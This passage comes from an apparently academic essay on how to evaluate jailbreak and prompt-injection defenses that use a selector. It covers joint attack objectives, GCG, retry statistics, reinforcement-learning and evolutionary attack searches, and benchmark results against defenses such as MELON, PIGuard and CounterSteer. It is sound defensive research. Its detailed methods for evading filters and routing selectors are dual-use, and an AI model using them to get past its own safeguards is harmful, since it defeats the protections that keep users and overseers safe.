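The evaluator then searches for prompts that change the selector's choice, without yet considering the model's answers. These prompts count only if they still make the original request. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) describes a check for harmful prompts that have been reworded to look innocent. The check keeps a prompt only if it pursues the original objective, stays in the same category of harm, looks harmless or ambiguous, and adds no operational details. The last condition matters because an attacker who supplies part of the answer learns less from the model.

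When an attack adds a string of odd characters, the request stays in place, but the string can still distract the model. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the answer addresses the request, as well as checking the wording. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) gives an example from SENTINEL, a defense that looks for harmful intent. An attack that only pushed the model to comply made the intent harder to detect, but the answers were often off-topic or garbled. When the objective also rewarded staying on topic, the intent became easier to detect again. The attacker's goals may really conflict, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two settings of one search on an old model. Testing several settings in between would show how much relevance the attacker has to give up for a given amount of evasion.

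These measurements give the evaluator a baseline for the joint attack. Suppose an attacker can move 70% of requests to the light component without changing their meaning, and attacks succeed on 60% of requests when the defense is forced to use that component. If the two outcomes were independent, a joint attack would succeed on about 42% of requests. A measured rate of 5% would mean either that the two goals conflict or that the joint search is failing. To find out which, the evaluator can restart the search from prompts that already achieve one of the goals.

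### The joint objective

For a target component $k$, the joint search looks for a prompt $x$ that minimizes

$$L_k(x)=L_{\text{beh}}\big(f_k(x)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{sel}}(x,k),$$

while still making the original request. The behavior term $L_{\text{beh}}$ is low when component $k$ gives a harmful answer. GCG's usual objective can serve as this term. The selector term $L_{\text{sel}}$ is low when the selector chooses $k$. If the selector gives each component a probability $\pi_k(x)$, the term can be $-\log \pi_k(x)$. If it sends prompts with a score $s(x)$ below a threshold $\tau$ to the target component, the term can be $\max(0,\,s(x)-\tau)$, which stops rewarding the search once the prompt has crossed the threshold.

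#### Why the weight matters

If $\lambda$ is too low, the search finds prompts that would beat component $k$ but never reach it. If it is too high, the prompts reach the component but get a refusal. The value of $\lambda$ means little by itself because the two terms can have very different scales, so the evaluator should record both terms and check that each one changes during the search.

Results can depend heavily on this choice, as they did in the tests of MTK. With one of Zhang and colleagues' objectives, the estimated rate of undetected harmful answers was 12% at $\lambda=0.1$, 0% at 0.3 and 18% at 0.8. An evaluator who tried only 0.3 would have reported a perfect defense. For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues picked the weight that produced the most harmful answers, whether or not the detector caught them. It would be better to maximize undetected harmful answers, using a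 small set of requests separate from the final test. For JBShield, changing the weights on the two detector scores moved the success rate between 0% and 50%.

Sometimes no fixed weight works. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, studied attacks that had to fool an image classifier and a detector together. They found that a weighted sum often pushes one term far past the point where it is satisfied while the other is still unmet. The right weight can also change during a single search. Their remedy is to work only on the unmet goal. Applied to a jailbreak defense, the rule would be

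$$L(x)=\begin{cases}L_{\text{beh}}(x) & \text{if component } k\text{'s answer is not yet harmful},\\ L_{\text{sel}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A step toward one goal can undo progress on the other, so a second version of the attack removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal. This version succeeded every time against one detector whose designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The first version's simpler rule needs no gradients, so an evaluator could also use it in a text search that only scores candidate prompts.

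#### Judging success on the real system

The objective only guides the search, so to decide whether an attack succeeded, the evaluator has to submit the prompt to the complete defense, with its real thresholds, random draws and later filters, and judge the answer. A prompt with a low loss can still fail, for example because the model agrees at first and then refuses, or because the score is just on the wrong side of the threshold. Some prompts with a higher loss may succeed, so promising intermediate prompts are worth submitting too.

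The evaluator also needs to check the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable when the model, attack or defense changes. An input-dependent defense can change its style of answer from one prompt to the next, so the evaluator should hand-label a sample of each component's answers from the forced-selection runs.

#### A good objective with a weak search

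*DataSentinel* (2025) shows that an attack with a sensible joint objective can still fail. Its defense detects prompt injection by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behavior. The detector still caught the paper's own adaptive attacks, which were optimized both to make the protected model follow the injected instruction and to pass the check. The term for passing the check was averaged over random keys because the attacker would not know the real one.

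Nasr and colleagues later pursued nearly the same two goals but searched differently, by training a language model to write the attacks. The training score weighted the secret-key term 1.5 times as heavily as the behavior term. Their attack got past the detector and made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

Evaluators sometimes attack the parts separately and combine the results. *SelfDefend* (2024) optimized one piece of a prompt against the screening model and another against the answering model. With GCG, these prompts succeeded against the answering model on over 40% of requests. If they rarely succeeded against the whole defense, that would be weak evidence of robustness, because the pieces may interfere with each other and a joint search could correct for that. Separate attacks can still be very effective. *STACK*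 (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) attacked a group of filters in stages and succeeded 71% of the time, although the filters had stopped every earlier attack on the same set of requests.

### Handling a hard choice

A hard choice gives the search no useful gradient, so the evaluator can replace it with a soft one. If the selector computes a score $s_k(x)$ for each component, the stand-in is

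$$w_k(x)=\frac{e^{s_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/T}},\qquad \tilde L(x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,L_{\text{beh}}\big(f_k(x)\big).$$

At a high temperature $T$, all the components contribute and the loss changes smoothly. As $T$ falls, the weights approach the selector's real choice. The search can start with a high $T$ and lower it gradually, or it can use the soft weights only to compute gradients and the real choice for everything else, as BPDA does for image defenses.

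The stand-in can mislead the search. A prompt may score well on the stand-in because the light component has half the weight there, while the real selector sends that prompt to the strict component. This is another reason to measure success only on the real system.

Alternatively, the evaluator can attack each branch separately, running the joint search once for each target component and keeping the best result for each request. This avoids the mixture and may not take more compute, because the mixture has to run all $K$ components on every candidate prompt, while each separate search runs only one. Separate attacks are therefore the better default for a defense with few components. For a gate such as JBShield's, each score that the attacker could suppress counts as a branch.

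Systems that make several choices in a row can have too many paths to attack one by one. The evaluator can use the forced-selection results to begin with paths that end at the weakest components.

### Handling a random choice

If the defense chooses at random, a single run is weak evidence of how well a prompt works. The search should average the loss over several runs, as EoT does for images. If a prompt's true success probability is 50%, the success rate measured over ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a small improvement is hard to detect. An evaluator who controls the random draws can use the same ones for every candidate prompt, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

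Averages are useful for guiding the search, but an attacker may need only one success. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an exact way to count retries from stored results. Suppose the evaluator runs each of $Q$ requests $M$ times, and request $i$ succeeds $c_i$ times. The expected success rate with $N$ tries is then

$$\text{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{\binom{M-c_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

Each fraction in the sum is the chance that $N$ stored runs picked at random all failed. If two of a request's 100 runs succeeded, for example, ten runs picked at random would include at least one success 19% of the time.

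A defense can let through far fewer tries than another and still fail on as many requests. On one model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of single tries and a separate filter stopped 95.6%. But with 100 tries per request, the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against the filter. SAGE's roughly 20 failures were spread over 12 requests, while the filter's roughly 440 were concentrated in 10. A defense that makes a new random decision on each try can therefore fail on many requests even if each try rarely succeeds.

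Retries count only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that its first 100 tries with one attack were a single attempt repeated, because the prompt was fixed and the model's random sampling was off. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. A low ratio can mean that the tries were repeats, but it can also come from a filter that always returns the same refusal.

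Running thousands of tries per request is expensive, but an evaluator can estimate the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1. They estimate its parameter $\alpha$ from $n$ tries per request and then predict

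$$\text{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the attack success rate is 20% after 100 tries and $\alpha=0.3$, the formula predicts 60% after 1,000. In tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes independent tries, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure.

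A judge's false alarms also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success across 100 harmless answers to the same request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests and measured a 100% success rate when it checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

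Some papers, such as *The Great Pretender* (2026), count a request as broken only if every try succeeds. That measures how reliable an attack is, which matters to someone who wants to share a prompt. A defender who wants to prevent even one harmful answer should count a request as broken if any try succeeds.

### When gradients are useless

Many selectors are closed to the evaluator or too irregular for any stand-in. The remaining methods propose a prompt, score the system's response, keep the best attempts and use them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues, whose study came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, tested four kinds of search on 12 defenses:

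- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG against one defense, RPO, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt. It succeeded 96% of the time.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions per example and updated the model's weights to favor what worked.
- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrote earlier attempts, and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search kept a varied collection of good attempts and stopped after at most 800 queries.
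- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Of the 12 defenses, three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two look for changes in a model's behavior during a hidden test. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against two of the retrained models, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Across all the attack methods, the success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses.

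The next table compares how a stored attack and the evolutionary search performed against prompt injection defenses. The protected model was an agent that used tools such as email, and the attacker controlled some of the text it read.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
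| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so it could not show whether any defense helped. The search revealed large differences between defenses. Spotlighting and PIGuard gave GPT-5 Mini some protection, and PromptGuard gave it none. Part of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from disrupting the agent, since Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74%.

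The search for attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model had a description of the defense. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a harmless substitute task, then raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without the description and 95% of the time with it. The search then found text that had different effects in the two runs. An evaluator of a selector can likewise give the attacking model a description of the selector and tell it which component handled each attempt. If real attackers would not have that information, the evaluator should label the result a stress test.

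#### People and automated search

People and the evolutionary search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, since many participants worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Among the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and it might do better with a newer model.

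Individual human attempts usually failed. Against MELON, under 3% of submissions succeeded on any model. A small team trying a few dozen prompts by hand could easily find no successful attack on a system that a larger group would break. Nasr and colleagues still advise researchers to spend some time attacking their own defense manually, because its designers are often best placed to see its weaknesses.

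#### Attacks that fool the score

An automated search optimizes the score it is given, even if that score no longer measures success. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which made the protected model likely to echo it. The resulting high score was little evidence about the defense. Attacks can exploit language-model judges in the same way, so Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand. Even the program that scored the human competition made mistakes, and people had to settle disputed cases.

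The 12 defenses mostly applied the same instructions, training or checks to every input, and none chose among several protections. So although the study is strong evidence that defenders need adaptive tests, it doesn't show that selectors are especially weak.

### Letting the attacker react

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain from retrying separately from how much they gain from learning. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a language model performs a task while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The attacker might try to extract a password or get a bad paper accepted. A program checks most outcomes against fixed rules, which avoids many of the problems with automated judges.

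Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. The attacker saw the defender's earlier responses, but the defender started fresh each round. After one round, attacks had succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. After 15 rounds, the figure was 7.9% to 16.8%, and it was still rising. (The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

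In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers with 15 tries won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and none when they could not. More tries alone therefore do not explain the increase, and counting independent retries would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. This is a good reason to generate new attacks for each version of a defense instead of replaying those that beat an earlier one. Using several attacking models also helps. The study's three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they also used three times as many contests.

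In another test on three scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could see the earlier rounds. A selector that reads the whole conversation might benefit in the same way, but an attacker can often open a new conversation for each attempt. The evaluator should therefore run the attack both within one conversation and with a new conversation for each attempt.

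## What an evaluation should run and report

The success rate of a joint attack doesn't show by itself whether the selector helped. If 20% of requests get through, the selector may deserve credit for stopping the rest, or one of its components might have stopped more without it. An evaluator needs other runs to tell which.

Two published guides cover much of the work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist from mistakes in earlier tests, mostly of image classifiers. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item. Croce and colleagues added six recommendations for defenses that adapt to each input:

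1. Transfer attacks from the undefended model, including attempts that came close but failed.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defense is more robust than the model without it.
3. Run strong white-box attacks on the whole defense.
4. If gradients fail, try several approximations.
5. Average over random choices, or fix the random seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and check that it beats the generic ones.

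The table adapts this guidance to a defense with a selector.

| Run | Question it answers | In the guides? |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | Does the attack work at all? | Yes, both |
| Each component alone | How weak is each protection once a prompt reaches it? | Partly: Carlini and colleagues test with parts removed |
| Best single component, same attack | Is choosing safer than not choosing? | Partly: Croce and colleagues compare with the plain model |
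| Random selection | Does reading the prompt help under attack? | No |
| Selector alone | How easily can an attacker change the choice and keep the request? | No |
| Joint attack | How often does the whole system fail? | Yes, both, as an adaptive attack on the full defense |
| Attacker picks the component | What happens if the selector fails completely? | No |
| Harmless prompts | What does the defense cost ordinary users? | Yes, Carlini and colleagues |
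| Success against attack budget | How much does more effort gain the attacker? | Yes, Carlini and colleagues |

The runs that the guides omit measure separately how hard it is to reach a component and how hard it is to defeat it. Testing an attacker who can pick the component requires no new attack, because the forced-selection runs already provide the needed results. This is a stress test rather than a forecast, because a real attacker may be unable to reach some components.

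### Comparing at the same cost to harmless users

The strict component will often have the lowest attack success rate simply because it refuses more, so a fair comparison has to include harmless prompts.

In an invented example, a strict component lets through 10% of attacks and refuses 30% of harmless prompts, while a light one lets through 60% and refuses 2%. A system that uses a selector to choose between them lets through 40% of attacks and refuses 6% of harmless prompts. Using the strict component at random one time in seven would also refuse 6% of harmless prompts but would let through about 53% of attacks, so the selector is useful. If a better joint attack raised the share of attacks that the selector system lets through to 55%, the random choice would be safer, at least against an attacker with one try. Retries help the attacker more when the choice is random, so both systems need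 testing with the same number of tries.

The harmless prompts should include some that look suspicious, like those in XSTest. Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of filters and prompt changes in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Of the combinations they recommended, the most protective raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval by 1.4%, but it rejected 7.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, none of which the model rejected without the defense.

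Carlini and colleagues also recommend showing how wrongful refusals change with the threshold. For a selector, the evaluator has to repeat the joint attack at each threshold, because prompts optimized against one threshold are only transfer attacks against another.

### Giving each attack the same budget

Luo and Han compared 19 attacks and gave every attack of the same general type an equal number of queries. The budgets were 5, 15, 36 or 80 queries per request, depending on the type. They counted a request as broken if any query succeeded:

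$$\text{ASR}_{@q}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v}).$$

Here $D$ is the set of requests, and $I$ is 1 if try $n$ with variant $v$ of the attack succeeds on request $d$. An attack with three variants and a budget of 36 gets 12 tries per variant.

They also sent the plain requests, with no jailbreak, the same number of times. On GPT-3.5, this succeeded on 46% of requests with 5 queries each and 67% with 80. On Vicuna, 80 queries each succeeded on 98% of requests, more than any of the four attacks that used a language model to write prompts. Given these results, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any new jailbreak that gets many tries with plain requests sent equally often.

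When a defense has several components, the joint attack and the attack on a single component should get the same total number of steps. If the joint search runs 500 steps on each of three target components, the attack on a single component should run 1,500. Otherwise the single component may look safer only because the evaluator attacked it less.

The attacks in CASCADE did not adapt to the defenses. Luo and Han chose five representative attacks by their success on undefended models. Four use fixed templates or suffixes, including one named "Adaptive", a published template with a published suffix. The fifth, ReNeLLM, has a language model rewrite the request, but without targeting any particular filter. The most protective combination cut attack success by an average of 97.4%, which is good evidence that it stops familiar jailbreaks but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who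 studies the filters, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

Evaluators should publish the result of every attempt, along with the curve of success against budget. Chouldechova and colleagues found that other researchers often cannot correct a mismatched comparison later because the original study logged too little detail.

### Counting requests and showing uncertainty

The success rate should cover every request the evaluator set out to test. Derya and Sunar's rates left out requests for which the search had produced no prompt, and crashed runs can cause the same problem. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) planned one attack on 16 samples, but only 12 runs finished, and none of them succeeded. If all four missing runs had succeeded, the rate would have been 25%.

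Each rate also needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near zero:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of requests, and $z=1.96$ gives a 95% interval. With no successes in 12 requests, the interval runs from 0% to 24%. With none in 52, it still reaches 6.9%.

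In the SemanticSmooth tests, direct PAIR attacks succeeded on 17 of 50 requests against the learned policy and 19 of 50 against constant summarizing. The rates differ by four percentage points, but their confidence intervals are 22% to 48% and 26% to 52%. If two defenses each faced 50 different requests and the true attack success rate was 36% for both, their counts of successful attacks would differ by at least two about three quarters of the time.

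Testing both defenses on the same requests helps because the comparison then depends only on the requests where they disagree. But a gap of two requests is still very weak evidence. If those two were the only disagreements and the defenses were equally good, both would favor the same defense half the time. With separate sets of requests, an evaluator would need about 2,250 requests per defense to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

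Extra attempts on the same requests do not replace testing more requests. In one test, Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 samples, for 432 attempts, but treated each sample as the unit when comparing defenses. Attempts on the same sample are not independent, because many wordings will succeed if the sample is easy to attack.

The final test should also use requests that were not used to choose the design. During development, a variant of CounterSteer let through 6.3% of one type of attack, compared with 12.6% for the existing version. In a single planned test on 24 new samples, the variant let through four (16.7%) and the existing version let through one (4.2%). This result removed the reason for preferring the variant, though such a small test does not prove that the variant was worse.

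### Signs that the attack is failing

If an adaptive attack succeeds less often than a stored one, its search has missed attacks that exist. Croce and colleagues noted this pattern in the original papers on the Mao defense and AID-purifier, and it also appears in the PromptRS results for SemanticSmooth.

Averages can hide the problem, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on each example. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$. The evaluator should report

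$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{ia}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\max_a\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{ia}.$$

If one attack succeeds on 10 of 50 requests and another succeeds on 10 different ones, each has a success rate of 20%. An attacker who uses both succeeds on 40%, but needs the budget of both attacks.

More steps should help a search at first and then stop helping, so Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the first search was too short. They note that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, which is a good reason to doubt the 200-step test of AlphaSteer. If the success rate stays near zero throughout, the result is harder to interpret because the search may never have made progress, but the evaluator can check whether the loss fell.

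An attack's success rate should keep rising as the attacker's task gets easier. For text, an evaluator can make the task easier by weakening the defense. In tests on 52 samples, reducing CounterSteer's strength by a fifth raised the success rate of one type of attack from 9.6% to 59.6%. An attack that fails at every defense strength is probably faulty.

An evaluator should try intermediate strengths as well as the extremes. In the same tests, attacks succeeded on 48 of 52 samples at an even lower strength, compared with 42 with no defense. The difference could be due to chance, but evaluators shouldn't assume that a weakened defense always does at least as well as none.

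An attack that fails even with the selector switched off is the clearest warning sign. For random defenses, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random choice, getting the attack to work, and then gradually restoring the randomness. An evaluator can likewise force the defense to use the light component first, then turn the selector on with a lenient threshold and tighten it. If the attack fails against the light component but works on the undefended model, the component may be stronger than expected. If it fails on both, the evaluator should fix the attack before testing anything else.

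The evaluator should also check that a new attack works on a defense with a known weakness, such as one built with a selector that reads only the first half of each prompt. If a joint search cannot exploit a fault this obvious, it is unlikely to find subtler ones.

### What a failed attack proves

CounterSteer protects agents from prompt injections in the output of tools such as email. It subtracts a fixed vector from the model's activations at every token of that output. It has no selector for an attacker to manipulate, but its tests show how a sensible attack can fail for a reason other than the strength of the defense.

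Russinovich gave GCG the exact vector and strength, and ran the search through the defended model. The search succeeded on 2 of 52 samples (interval 1.1% to 13.0%) when the goal was to make the agent call a tool chosen by the attacker. It succeeded on 1 of 52 when the goal was to change a detail in a call that the user wanted, but the plain injection had also succeeded on that sample, so the search added no successes for this goal.

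Russinovich declined to report the second result as white-box robustness, although it looks like strong protection. The search rewarded the model for making the altered call immediately, but in 306 real successes of this type, the model always reasoned first. The search may therefore have failed because it targeted the wrong point in the response.

Russinovich then aimed a second search at the point after the model's own reasoning. It did no better, but it made little progress, ending with a median loss of 2.7. If the loss is an average over tokens, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% per token. A gradient-free search over 24 wordings succeeded on 13 of 18 samples. The samples were not the same, but a black-box attack doing so much better than a white-box one is a clear sign that the white-box attack is weak.

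How much a failed attack should reassure a developer depends on how likely it was to find a weakness. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the defense has a serious weakness, and let $d$ be the probability that the attack would find it. After a failed attack, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 90% and $d$ is 20%, a failed attack lowers the probability only to 88%. If $d$ is 95%, the probability falls to 31%. Nobody can measure $d$ exactly, but the estimate should be higher for an attack that finds deliberately planted weaknesses than for one that does not.

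An evaluator can also check whether the attack is optimizing the right objective. Successful prompts from the forced-selection runs, or from human testers, should have a lower loss than similar prompts that failed. If they don't, the objective is a poor measure of success. GCG usually optimizes for an opening phrase of agreement, which may be the wrong target when a model reasons before it answers.

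### Objections to this standard

#### Real attackers lack white-box access

White-box tests may overstate the danger to a commercial product, because attackers usually cannot see its weights. Carlini and colleagues justify such tests with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the system's responses. A fresh random draw for each prompt meets both conditions, but a selector's weights probably meet neither, because replacing them requires retraining and attackers can learn about the selector by watching what it does.

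Attackers may also be able to rebuild the defense's vector. Russinovich simulated an attacker who followed CounterSteer's published recipe on the same public model. The attacker's vector was almost identical to the real one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.974. The recipe always picks the same training samples, which helped the vectors match, but a vector made from a larger set of samples still had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.91.

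A white-box success does not show what an ordinary customer could do, so evaluators should report both white-box and black-box success rates. The white-box rate measures the defense's underlying strength, while the black-box rate is a better guide to current risk. Carlini and colleagues also say that attackers in a test should stay within the limits that the defense claims to handle.

#### Custom attacks are expensive and hard to compare

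Luo and Han used about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time without designing an attack for any particular defense. They argue that attacks chosen for particular defenses could look cherry-picked. A fixed set of attacks makes comparisons simpler, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it can miss some defenses' weaknesses. A fairer evaluation would fix the requests, queries and computing time, and let evaluators choose the attack.

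Automation can reduce the work this takes. AutoDojo, a 2026 program, repeatedly rewrites a prompt injection while testing it against the defended agent. Russinovich ran it for six rounds against several defenses. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B. PIGuard is a filter, and AGRI uses a probe to decide when to start the model's reasoning with a warning about injections.

| Defense | Stored attacks | AutoDojo | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defense |
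|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 73.0% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 0.6% | 36.0% | 62.7% |
| AGRI | 10.0% | 41.1% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 7.2% | 18.8% | 94.1% |

Testing with AutoDojo turned a near tie between AGRI and CounterSteer into a clear difference. This change does not measure adaptation alone, because the two tests used different scenarios and AutoDojo starts with four fixed texts. Those texts accounted for 33 of the 36 percentage points against PIGuard and 86% of the successes against AGRI. The success curve is useful here because it shows how much success came from the starting texts and how much the search added.

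In many of the successful attacks on AGRI, the selector's probe detected the attack and the defense added its text, but the model followed the injection anyway. Russinovich built this version of AGRI from its published description, so the original might do better.

AI agents can do more of the work of adaptive testing. They had already broken some of the image defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*. For the CounterSteer study, agents wrote and ran the experiments under human direction, while other agents tried to refute each result and found real mistakes, including a mislabeled budget. This weakens the argument that adaptive tests need too much skilled labor, though it does not show that an agent can evaluate a new selector unaided.

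Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them. Developers could save later evaluators most of that work by releasing the code and the trained selector, with one command that runs the complete defense.

#### Partial protection still has value

A defense can be useful even if it often fails against persistent attackers. In the search over 24 wordings, CounterSteer cut the success rate of a single try from 70.8% to 30.3%. But an attacker who tried every wording still succeeded on 13 of 18 samples, compared with all 18 without the defense.

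Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attackers who ignore the defense to be "of very limited utility". This seems too strong for a consumer product, where many people probably copy jailbreaks from the internet. A developer can fairly claim protection against known prompts if the test measured that. The claim is less useful for requests about weapons, where one success may cause serious harm. Partial protection also has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden it puts on harmless users. If attacks are rare and do little damage, even a small burden may be too much.

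#### Publishing attacks carries risk

Attack code helps other researchers check a result, but it can also help attackers. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defense they broke before submitting *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), and then released all the code. All but one of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the first message. Russinovich also released attack code, arguing that the techniques were already public and that withholding the code would hinder scrutiny more than it would hinder attackers.

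These arguments are convincing for research prototypes, which few people depend on. They are weaker for a selector that guards a product in use, where a working prompt could cause harm before the developer fixes the fault. Luo and Han reported their findings to the companies concerned and did not release the harmful answers. An evaluator of a deployed selector could go further and share the prompts only with the developer and an outside evaluator who can confirm the result, while still publishing the objective, budget and success rates.
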